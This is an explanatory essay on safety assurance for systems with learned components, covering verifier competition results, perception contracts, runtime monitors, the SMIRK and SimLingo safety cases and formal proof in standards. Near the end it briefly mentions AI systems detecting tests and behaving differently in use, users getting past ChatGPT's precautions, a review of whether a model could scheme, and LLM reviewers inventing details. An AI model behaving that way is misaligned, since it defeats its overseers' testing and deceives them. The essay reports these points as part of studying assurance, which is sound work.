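| Cut-down object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | It still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
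| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The answer survives pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The answer survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | The answer survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | The answer survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

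The figure of 94 per cent makes the field look a little better than it is. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. The teams also voted on which problem sets to include in the main track.

The type of network, its training and the amount of change the property allows all affect whether the tool can settle a problem. Size alone is not the obstacle, since the tool settled every problem for the largest network and far fewer for the small transformers. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car's camera probably moves further than that when someone shuts a door, so a proof for such small distances would not cover that movement.

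The traffic-sign results show a different limit, which a better verifier would not remove. These classifiers recognise 82 to 96 per cent of German signs, but in most of the problems α,β-CROWN found a permitted change to the input that altered the answer, so the property to be proved was false.

Training a network to be provably robust helps, but it lowers accuracy. Some of the best such networks classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. One of them is right on 84 per cent of the photographs, and provably stays right on 66 per cent when each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8, the corresponding network's figures are only 57 and 35 per cent. A pedestrian detector that has to succeed in more than 999 encounters out of 1,000 needs far better results than these.

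Assessors should also be wary of the tools' answers, because the competition does not yet require proofs that an independent checker can verify. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. On the transformer problems, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. Its makers may have found a better method, but ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers could not easily catch false proofs on the transformer problems, because the people who set these problems had removed most of the ones with counterexamples.

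Rushby's figure of 1 in 100,000 for an unsound prover therefore looks much too low for this kind of tool. Running several such tools on the same problem would help. One candidate is Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It came second, settled 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

Computers also round their results, while many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples this year to deal with such differences, but a case very close to the boundary can still change from safe to unsafe depending on how the software runs.

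### The pedestrian whom nobody reported

The car's braking proof avoids these difficulties by assuming that the detector reports pedestrians in time. If the detector fails to report a pedestrian, that assumption is false, so the theorem "if the assumptions hold, the car stops in time" remains true even if the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated valet parking system that must not collide with pedestrians while it is moving. Its emergency brake acts when a learned detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. Proving that the brake responds correctly to the detector would not establish that the system meets this requirement, because the detector could miss a pedestrian.

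Zheng and colleagues discuss a general problem with the many systems that convert what a network perceives into a symbolic model of the world, such as a list of objects and their positions, and then reason about the model. If the list omits a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be formally correct even though the model is wrong. Checking the logic more carefully won't help, because the error is in the list.

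One proposal is that each item in the model should include information about how the system arrived at it, how uncertain it is and when it is valid. The controller could then be cautious around a pedestrian the detector was unsure about. This would not help with a pedestrian the detector had missed altogether, because the model would contain no item for that pedestrian. The system would also have to record which parts of the road it had failed to see clearly.

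### Contract proofs

Engineers can state what they need from the detector as a perception contract. Let *d* be the true distance to the pedestrian, and let *e* stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the weather and the pedestrian's coat. The detector's report is *h*(*d*, *e*). The contract *M* gives a set *M*(*d*) of acceptable reports for each distance. Two conditions must hold:

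- **Conformance:** *h*(*d*, *e*) is in *M*(*d*) for every distance and environment the engineers intend to cover.
- **Sufficiency:** the rest of the system is safe as long as every report is in *M*(*d*).

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to automatic aircraft landing and proves that if a contract is valid, the real system meets its requirement. The contract must cover every state the aircraft can reach, and those states depend on what the perception system reports, so the argument can look circular. Starting with a very rough overestimate of the reachable states avoids this problem, and can be enough to prove something much more precise.

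The car needs 23.0 m to stop, so a report of 25 m can overstate the distance by 1.9 m without causing a collision. The contract could therefore require the detector to report every pedestrian in the car's path at a stated distance of at least 25 m, and never to overstate the distance by more than 1.9 m. The engineers can use the same arithmetic as before to prove that these requirements are sufficient. Checking the detector against the contract would also have exposed the misplaced camera described earlier, which overstated the distance by 2.5 m.

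Engineers can't prove in the same way that the detector meets its contract, because the contract covers every coat and every kind of light. They need data, which can show only how often the detector breaks the contract. Engineers sometimes learn the contract itself from data. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a learned contract that converts a perceived value into a set of states the system might be in, and its use in landing a small drone despite large perception errors. The contract had an error below 0.2 per cent on its test set. That is a good result, but a proof that relies on this contract is subject to the same error, and to doubt about whether the test set resembled real use.

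### Measured error rates as assumptions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that a contract ensures safety when the component meets it, but does not indicate how safe the system is when the component breaks it. For a detector that sometimes breaks its contract, the alternative is to put measured error rates into the model and calculate the probability of a collision.

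Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a system very like the braking car. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a learned detector called YOLO11 examines each image. The car brakes only when the detector finds the obstacle. The method has three steps before the final calculation:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bands.
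2. In each band, count how often the detector finds the obstacle, and calculate a confidence interval for the true detection rate.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the rate within the band, which a curve fitted to all the data helps to estimate.

A program called a model checker then combines these intervals with a model of the car and its brakes. Given the intervals, it calculates the lowest and highest possible probability that the car avoids a collision.

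Suppose there are ten bands and the engineers want 99 per cent confidence that all ten intervals are right. They split the remaining 1 per cent equally among the bands, so each interval needs 99.9 per cent confidence. If the detector finds the obstacle in 930 of 1,000 images in one band, the interval runs from roughly 0.90 to 0.95. If the fitted curve changes by 0.04 across the band, the engineers extend the interval by 0.04 at each end, giving 0.86 to 0.99. Narrower bands need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its interval is wider to begin with.

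Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 observations from 500 simulated approaches at a constant speed. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 72 km/h, and it crashed in 330 runs. For every band width they tried, the calculated range contained the true safety rate, as far as the 500 runs could show. An earlier method that used the measured detection rates without intervals never produced a range that contained it. The calculation accurately reflects how unsafe the system is, which a proof about the controller alone could not do.

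The guarantee depends on assumptions that the data do not fully establish. The widening in step 3 must be at least as large as the real variation within each band, and engineers can't check this without knowing the true detection rates. The model also treats the detector's errors at a given distance as independent from one image to the next. This could be badly wrong for pedestrians. If a detector finds pedestrians in 90 per cent of images and its errors are independent, it will miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 times. If it misses pedestrians because they are wearing dark coats, it could miss nearly one in ten of them in all five images. The experiment did not test this, since the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius.

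### When conditions change

Detection rates measured in summer may not hold in winter. The theorem remains true, but its assumptions may no longer describe the car. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on perception contracts and similar models gave no guarantees for such changes.

The proposed guarantee has two layers. Engineers first build a model with ranges of error rates, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and prove that any system within those ranges is safe with probability at least 1 − β. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there lie within the ranges. The result is a claim such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the system is safe in at least 99.9 per cent of runs".

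If the engineers assume the worst whenever the ranges are wrong, the overall probability of failure in this example could be as high as

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

or about 1 in 10. Almost all of that comes from doubt about whether the model fits the new environment. A better proof would hardly help, while more data from the new environment might. Wider ranges would also make a fit more likely, but the engineers could then prove less about safety.

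In tests on a synthetic example and a simulated car climbing a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. But it needs data from the changed conditions, so it can't protect a car in snow if its engineers have no data from snow.

The hazard log can help by listing the conditions to watch for. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from a hazard such as a car hitting a hidden pedestrian, trace its causes with a fault tree, and extract measurable conditions such as rain, fog and lighting. While the car is in use, its sensors supply the current values to a Bayesian network, which updates the confidence in the detector. This connects the hazard log to the test evidence, because it helps detect when the car has left the conditions the tests covered.

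The limits on those conditions also need justification. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs by fitting simple rules to simulation results. Under two of their example rules, driving in heavy rain at speeds above 57 km/h is acceptable when visibility is at most 2,615 m but not when visibility is better. This looks like an accident of the data, and an engineer should question it before a car relies on it.

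### Monitor proofs

A monitor proof tries to avoid depending on the learned component. Let *S* be the set of states from which a simple fallback, such as full braking, can still prevent an accident. Engineers prove two things:

- From any state in *S*, the fallback keeps the system in *S* and prevents the accident.
- If the learned component could take the system out of *S* before the next check, the monitor hands control to the fallback now.

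A system that starts in *S* then never leaves it, however badly the learned component behaves. Engineers call this design a Simplex architecture, and Zheng and colleagues use it as the final safeguard in their framework. They also describe a milder version, called a shield, that blocks or changes individual actions without taking over completely.

The design works best when the learned component makes decisions. Suppose a learned program drives the car at a steady 50 km/h and a monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 s. The car covers 1.4 m between checks and needs 23.0 m to stop, so the monitor must apply the brakes once the distance falls below about 24.4 m. The car would then stop before a stationary obstacle however badly the learned program drove.

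This assumes that the monitor has the correct distance. In the braking car, the learned component is the detector, which supplies that distance. If the monitor relies on the same detector, it will miss the same pedestrians, and the guarantee of safety "whatever the component does" does not hold.

The engineers could give the monitor its own radar. It would only have to detect whether something solid is within 24.4 m, which is much easier to specify than recognising pedestrians. The engineers would still need test data to show that the radar reliably detects people, including small children. Like any second channel that can brake by itself, the radar would make H3 worse, for example by braking for a parked car on a bend.

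The engineers could also reverse the default, so that the car keeps its speed only while a sensor confirms that the next 25 m of road are clear, and slows down otherwise. If the sensor reported nothing, the car would then stop instead of driving on. The sensor could still report a clear road when somebody is standing in it, so the engineers would need to measure how often that happens.

A monitor also can't observe everything that matters, such as whether a person on the pavement is about to step out. Engineers often have to use test results to set its thresholds, such as how uncertain the detector may become before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees, even when the logic that uses them is verified.

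### From robustness to a failure rate

Robustness results concern single images, while an assessor wants to know how often the detector will fail in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two in 2021. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every image in a cell should get the same answer. The probability of a wrong answer on a randomly chosen image is then

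the sum, over all cells, of (share of real use in the cell) × (fraction of the cell that the network gets wrong).

The operational profile gives the share of inputs that fall in each cell, and robustness checks give the fraction of each cell that the network gets wrong. If a verification tool proves that the network is right throughout a cell, that fraction is zero. Otherwise, engineers can estimate it by sampling images from the cell.

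Three very large cells are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose 65 per cent of the car's images come from dry days, 15 per cent from wet days and 20 per cent from nights, and the detector gets 0.02, 0.1 and 1 per cent of them wrong. The overall rate is

0.65 × 0.0002 + 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00228,

or about 1 in 440. Night driving accounts for 88 per cent of the total, so that is where the engineers should look for improvements. If nights make up 40 per cent of driving in winter and dry days only 45 per cent, the rate rises to about 1 in 240. The engineers can work this out without testing the detector again, provided that winter nights are no harder than summer ones.

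Real cells are much harder to deal with. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in half would already produce more than 10^2,400 cells. Engineers can examine only a tiny sample and must estimate from limited data how real use is spread over the rest. They also have to assume that images with different correct answers never fall in the same cell. The result is a failure rate per image. To get a rate per pedestrian, they need to know how often the detector misses the same person in many images in a row.

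The method is still useful because it lets the argument weight network proofs by how often the car will encounter the situations they cover. Proofs about images the car will rarely encounter reduce the estimate very little, so a few proofs about common situations can reduce it more than a thousand about rare ones.

### What retraining invalidates

Engineers who correct one line of a conventional program can often work out which parts of its behaviour will change. But retraining a network adjusts many of its parameters at once, so a detector that learns to recognise dark coats may get worse at recognising umbrellas. The table shows what happens to each piece of evidence when the engineers retrain the detector, and when they sell the car in a new city with the detector unchanged.

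| Evidence | After retraining | In a new city |
|---|---|---|
| Network proofs | Void, but software can rerun them | Still true, though perhaps about the wrong images |
| Braking proof, given the contract | Stands if the contract is unchanged | Stands if speeds, brakes and roads still fit its assumptions |
| Measured rate at which the detector breaks the contract | Void | Doubtful until new data confirm it |
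| Monitor proof | Stands if the monitor does not use the detector | Stands if the monitor's own sensor works there |
| Operational profile | Stands | Void |
| Fraction of each cell that the detector gets wrong | Void | Stands for cells the engineers have already examined |

Rerunning 4,602 network proofs, with a limit of 100 seconds each, would take one machine at most about five days. Repeating the test encounters takes much longer, and the engineers would have to do it every time they retrain the detector. An independent monitor becomes more attractive the more often the detector changes, because the monitor's proof and sensor tests remain valid after each update.

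## Published assurance arguments that combine the evidence

Published arguments tend to be less complete than the braking car example, which was invented to include a proof, a hazard log and a test report. Of the four described here, two rest on proofs about robots that their engineers had not yet tested, and two concern learned driving systems that had no proofs.

### From hazard to proof in an inspection rover

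The clearest link between a hazard log and a proof is in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, from a project at NASA and several universities. In 2021, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built an assurance argument for a rover that explores a square grid indoors. The rover has to visit every spot that is hotter than expected, avoid obstacles and recharge when necessary. It was a design for trying out the tools, not part of a real mission.

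They started with failure modes and effects analysis, which asks how each part of a design could fail and what would happen if it did. Their hazard log has 25 hazards. The two main ones are losing the rover and ending the inspection before it has visited every hot spot. One way to lose the rover is to let its battery run out, and they followed this hazard through six steps:

1. **Log entry.** The log lists running out of battery as a hazard, with its causes and its consequence, the loss of the rover.
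2. **Mitigation.** The charger has a fixed position, so the rover can always estimate whether it has enough charge to get there. If the battery drains faster than expected, the rover abandons its task and returns.
3. **Requirement.** "The rover shall not run out of battery."
4. **Formal requirement.** An engineer rewrites this in restricted English as "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0". A tool called FRET translates it into the logical formula H(battery > 0), where H means "at every moment so far".
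5. **Proof.** A model checker called Kind 2 derives the formula from the properties required of two components, the battery monitor and the interface that carries out the rover's plans. This took less than 20 seconds.
6. **Argument.** The result supports a goal in the branch of the argument about the battery hazard. Other goals beside it cover whether the formula matches the English, whether the tools are trustworthy, and whether the various models of the design agree with each other.

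The goals in step 6 serve as a confidence argument. The engineers relied on manual review to check that the restricted English matched the original requirement, which is where Rushby would expect the worst mistakes. The proof is only as good as its model of the battery, so the argument still depends on the hazard log. If a real battery drained faster than the model allows, the rover would depend on the mitigation in step 2, and someone would have to test that mitigation on a real rover.

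The engineers could not prove that the rover never hits an obstacle, because they had no model of its vision system. Instead, they used another tool, Event-B, to prove that the rover never plans a route through a known obstacle. As with the braking car, the theorem does not cover obstacles that the system fails to detect. Bourbouh and colleagues acknowledge that everything depends on the rover's estimate of its own position being accurate, which they could not prove either.

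The proof that the rover visits every hot spot covers grids of at most 4 × 4 squares. Kind 2 took minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and hours for a 4 × 4 grid, and it had not finished larger grids after several days. A reader who saw only "verified" in the argument might not realise that the proof has this limit.

### Updating an argument automatically

Bourbouh and colleagues connected the tools largely ad hoc. This took specialists a lot of work, much of which they would have to repeat whenever the design changed. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi point out that a model may turn out to omit an essential detail, so engineers have to revise models and arguments even after a successful verification. They cite a study of assurance practice that found engineers mostly managed the effects of change by hand.

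Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of this for a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A controller called the safety wrapper slows the robot (Caution mode) when it detects raised radiation and stops it when radiation is critical. In both cases, the wrapper also ignores the operator's commands.

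The argument uses results from two model checkers. FDR4 showed that the wrapper can never get stuck and always responds in the same way to the same events. PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its mission. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of PRISM properties, a plugin reruns the checks and rebuilds the PRISM part of the argument, with one goal for each property and the result as its evidence. Engineers still have to link FDR4 results by hand.

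Automatic updates keep the argument consistent with the formulas, but the formulas can be wrong. One property is supposed to guarantee that a warning-level reading always triggers Caution mode. The published formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where "rad = 1" is a warning-level reading, "sw = 1" is Caution mode, and F means "eventually". The formula requires the robot to be certain to get a warning-level reading in Caution mode at some point. A robot that never encounters raised radiation would violate it, however good its wrapper.

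In the published model, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each move and, if it doesn't stray, a 90 per cent chance of a safe reading. It therefore makes all four moves with only safe readings in (0.99 × 0.9)⁴, or 63 per cent, of missions. The formula is false for this model, even if the wrapper works exactly as its designers intended. The formula for critical radiation has the same flaw.

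These mistakes would at least cause false alarms, which engineers are likely to investigate. A formula that was too weak would pass, and the plugin would add it to the argument as a supported goal.

The same model shows why calculating probabilities is useful. The robot starts with a full battery and uses 20 per cent of a full charge on each normal move, so it finishes a routine patrol with 20 per cent left. The safety threshold is 30 per cent, but the model checks the charge only before each move, so the last move can take it below the threshold. One of the PRISM properties is the probability that this happens, and calculating it should alert the engineers to the problem.

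Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate more of the process. Engineers fill in a template in controlled English, and software generates the formula, sends it to a suitable model checker or theorem prover, and puts the result into the argument. The software can repeat these steps without human help when the design changes, but if the requirements change, somebody has to rewrite them in the controlled English. Templates should prevent some mistakes like the one about Caution mode, since specialists can check each template once, but an engineer can still choose the wrong template.

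Hazard analysis can supply the requirements for such a process. *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers* (Rafiq, Bishop and Watson, 2026) uses a tunnel-inspection robot as its example. The engineers modelled and verified 29 behaviours, which cover the robot's mission and hazards such as gas, flooding and poor visibility.

Automatic updates also require someone to notice that the system has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company may update without notice. The owner of the application could then be relying on test results for a model that is no longer in use. It would be safer to insist on a fixed version, or at least to rerun the tests regularly.

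### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

None of the arguments for these robots covers a learned component. For learned components, many published arguments follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance that Hawkins and others at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each ending with its own argument, and provides GSN templates for these arguments.

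*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK is much like the invented car, and its assurance argument is public.

| AMLAS stage | What engineers do | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Made the pedestrian recogniser responsible for two hazards |
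| 2. Requirements | Write and check specific requirements for the component | Set limits on errors, such as missing no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification | Generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and assess it on the internal test data | Trained one model to detect pedestrians and used another to detect unfamiliar images |
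| 5. Verification | Test or formally verify the model, using data that did not influence its training | Used tests only, because methods for testing such networks were more mature |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole system | Tested the braking system in the simulator |

The full AMLAS process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. This helps assessors check that none are missing, but AMLAS does not specify how low an error rate should be or how much testing is enough. It also starts from the system's safety requirements, so any gaps in the hazard analysis carry over.

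The SMIRK team identified two hazards in a workshop. One is a missed pedestrian, which corresponds to H1 for the invented car. The other, "ghost braking", is braking for something that is not a pedestrian, much like H3. The team judged a missed pedestrian more severe, but thought the driver could usually still brake, whereas ghost braking would give the driver no chance to intervene.

SMIRK has no equivalent of the wet road (H2) or the lorry behind, because its argument covers only country roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. This restriction made a complete argument possible. It also removes much of the danger from ghost braking, which is worst when another vehicle is close behind.

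When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK's learned detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. SMIRK then checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. Each extra check makes ghost braking less likely, but adds another way to ignore a real person. For example, the detector might recognise someone in an unusual costume, but SMIRK might then reject the detection because the image doesn't resemble the training data.

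### How good are SMIRK's requirements and data?

One of SMIRK's requirements limits repeated misses of the same person. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image. This is stricter than the 7 per cent limit. A detector that missed 7 per cent of pedestrians, independently from image to image, would miss two or more times in 4.2 per cent of sequences, and would need a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent to meet the requirement. A detector that missed certain pedestrians every time, for example because of their dark coats, could do so in only 1 per cent of sequences.

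The team also required the detector to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93 per cent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in tests that it was suitable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. A team building a real car would need to derive the figure that way, and would probably arrive at a much stricter one.

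The 4,928 scenarios involve only eight computer-generated people, each in 616 scripted scenarios, so they are not necessarily more evidence than the invented car's 4,602 encounters. The team trained the detector on three of these people, all adults. The data for final verification contain three others, including a child and a construction worker. This is a good test of whether the detector recognises people unlike those in its training data, but three figures are far too few to support a failure rate for the pedestrians a real car would encounter.

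The evidence about ghost braking is weaker still. Only 100 scenarios contain objects that should not trigger the brakes, and all these objects are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator especially limits the value of such examples. They conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK as they define it, and warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

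### Cars that follow instructions

Some newer driving systems use a single learned model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into driving actions. This introduces a new kind of hazard. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote an assurance argument for one such system, SimLingo. They listed its functions and how each could fail, and considered the effects in nine situations, including overtaking and reversing. They rated each hazard by severity, likelihood and how easily someone could control it. They also listed what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction, which a hazard analysis would normally leave out.

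The argument has one branch for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. One goal from the hazard analysis is that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions when reversing. Under the published procedure, the analyst then looks for suitable evidence in the system's existing documents.

This last step is a weakness, since an analyst who searches existing documents for support may accept whatever they find. It would be better to decide what evidence the goal needs and then run the tests. For reversing, an assessor would want to know whether the camera can see behind the car, and how often SimLingo refuses to reverse when a person is there. The argument also applies only in a simulator where other road users behave randomly, which may not resemble real traffic.

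One reason given for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator. A better safety reason is that a car that ignores a sensible request to pull over could endanger its passengers.

It would be very hard to prove that SimLingo rejects every dangerous instruction, because "dangerous instruction" is as hard to define formally as "pedestrian". A monitor with its own rear sensor would avoid this problem for reversing.

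### What each kind of evidence found

| System | Hazard analysis | Proof | Tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rover | 25 hazards | The modelled battery never runs out, and planned routes avoid known obstacles | None on a finished rover | Interim, since the system was incomplete |
| Nuclear robot | No hazard log | The safety wrapper never gets stuck | None on a physical robot | Only part of an argument |
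| SMIRK | Two kinds of hazard | None | In a simulator | The evidence is "sufficient" |
| SimLingo | Failures in nine situations | None | Whatever the existing documents contain | "Sufficiently safe" |

The engineers state their conclusions in words rather than as probabilities. None of the four systems had both a proof and a test for the same claim, so there are no reports of the two disagreeing. We can't tell from these cases how much tests add to a proof in practice, or whether proofs and tests share mistakes as often as Littlewood and Wright feared.

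The published arguments show that different activities find different problems. Hazard analysis led the rover's engineers to add a component that checks the map for errors, such as the charger and an obstacle being in the same place. A proof about the original design might have assumed that the map was sensible. Writing the requirements formally raised many questions about what they meant, even though most of the requirements had looked straightforward in English.

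The proof tool Kind 2 ran out of time on some properties, while Event-B could handle more complex ones about the planner. Kind 2 had not refuted the properties it timed out on, so the two tools' results did not conflict. The engineers also simplified the design to make it easier to verify, for example by numbering the squares of the grid instead of giving each one two coordinates.

Reviewers found gaps in SMIRK's requirements before the main tests began. They inspected the requirements separately, then met to compare findings. One inspection led to two new requirements, that the detector should recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. Tests based on the old requirements might not have revealed the omissions. The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained, and the same method can estimate how many hazards are missing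 from a log.

### Who checks the argument?

In all four cases, the same people wrote the argument and published the account of how well it worked. SMIRK's argument went through journal peer review, which is more outside scrutiny than many published examples get. But none of the four studies covered a system in service, so there are no accident records to compare with the arguments.

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes the British nuclear industry's stricter approach, a two-legged justification for complex technology such as software. One leg shows that the manufacturer followed good practice and made up for any shortfalls. The other consists of checks by people independent of the manufacturer, such as static analysis and statistical testing. Engineers cannot claim credit for the same technique in both legs, which should make shared mistakes less likely. Stroud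 asks whether independent checkers of AI can do more than test the system from outside.

Outsiders have also begun to review arguments about frontier AI. Stroud mentions an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check such arguments, and that a registry keep the approved versions so reviewers can trace changes.

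Language models could reduce the effort of reviewing assurance arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this led by Gerhard Yu, who also led the SimLingo study. His team asked four models to review four published assurance arguments against criteria from the GSN standard, including whether the argument was well formed and whether its reasons were convincing. With three styles of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

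The models gave the arguments average marks between 2.5 and 3.75, on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed). The statistic for agreement between the models was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It treats marks of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, so it may understate how consistent the models were.

Some of the comments were useful. One model's review of an argument for a painkiller pump pointed out that no evidence was given for the claim that overdoses had been dealt with. Prompts that broke the review into steps made the reviews much more informative, improving the average score from 3.2 to about 1.5 on a scale where 1 was best. But all four models' reviews sometimes included invented details, such as references to parts of an argument that did not exist.

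One of the researchers scored all 960 reviews without an answer key, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The scores therefore measure how helpful the reviews seemed, not what share of the real flaws they found. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also far behind the best available at the end of 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now.

Evidence about human reviewers is also scarce, although all 19 practitioners in the interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber relied on human review. A better experiment would give people and current models realistic arguments with known flaws added, then count the flaws each reviewer found and the false alarms each raised. Two of the arguments in the 2025 experiment already contained known errors, such as duplicate labels, so starting would have been easy.

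## Whether a proof should count for more

The braking car's assessor has to decide whether to ask for another theorem, another thousand test encounters or another month on the hazard log.

Some engineers rank proof above every other kind of evidence. Critics reply that a proof concerns a mathematical object, so it can't guarantee that a physical car is safe. Others refuse to rank evidence until they know which claim it is meant to support.

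### Proof in safety standards

The main argument for proof is that it covers every case its model allows, whereas the 4,602 encounters are only a sample.

Safety standards partly support this argument. IEC 61508 assigns safety functions an integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, a system that acts only on demand must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The 2010 edition "highly recommends" formal proof at this level, according to *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, a page from Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools.

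In an earlier edition of the standard, the table of techniques for checking code gave dynamic testing the strongest rating from level 2 upwards, and gave probabilistic testing the same ratings as proof at every level. The standard therefore favours proof as an addition to testing, but does not quite rank proof above it.

A recommendation to use formal proof also doesn't specify what to prove, so a team could comply by proving something minor. A technical specification from IEC (2024) partly addresses this with a table of the properties that mathematical and logical techniques can assure. IEC also says the third edition of the standard's software part clarifies the requirements for formal methods. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from the Albanian standards body DPS, shows that edition reaching the formal approval stage in June 2026.

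Aviation goes further and lets proof replace some tests. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe. Coverage measurements help engineers find gaps in their tests, missing requirements and code that serves no requirement. A proof has no test cases to measure, so DO-333 asks engineers to show four other things:

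- They have fully verified each requirement and justified every assumption behind the proof.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output.
- Data flows from inputs to outputs only as the design intended.
- No code lacks a requirement. Engineers have to check this by review or some other analysis that is not formal.

Airbus has used proof instead of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. For each function, an engineer writes down what must be true before and after it runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less effort overall than unit testing, especially during maintenance. Airbus still tested the integrated software, including its timing and interaction with the hardware. It also analysed the compiled code to check that the compiler had preserved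 the proved properties.

Dassault-Aviation tried using proof to check what its flight-control software does with abnormal inputs, a problem for which tests were costly and inconclusive. One tool proved about 85 per cent of a few hundred properties, and a second handled the rest. Engineers had previously justified these properties by hand.

The aviation rules treat proof as another way to meet existing objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using proof on executable code does not change the objectives for verifying that code, but adds one for checking the verification results.

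The older approach has a good record too. Moy and Ledinot note that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since the previous standard, DO-178B, appeared in 1992. Engineers achieved this mostly with tests and reviews. But this record excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements, which Rushby considers the main source of failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

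"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2. A proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, is at level 9, and level 10 is for proofs short enough for people to read. It treats level 8 or above as necessary for strong guarantees.

Their best argument is that an attacker can search for the inputs that testers missed. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use.

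These are good reasons to be wary of clean tests of AI, but they don't make every proof better than every test. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a separate scale from 0 to 5, and put a learned simulator that nobody can inspect at level 1. A proof could be at level 9 on the other scale and still be about such a simulator.

They also give a simple formula for doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least

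(1 − ε)ⁿ.

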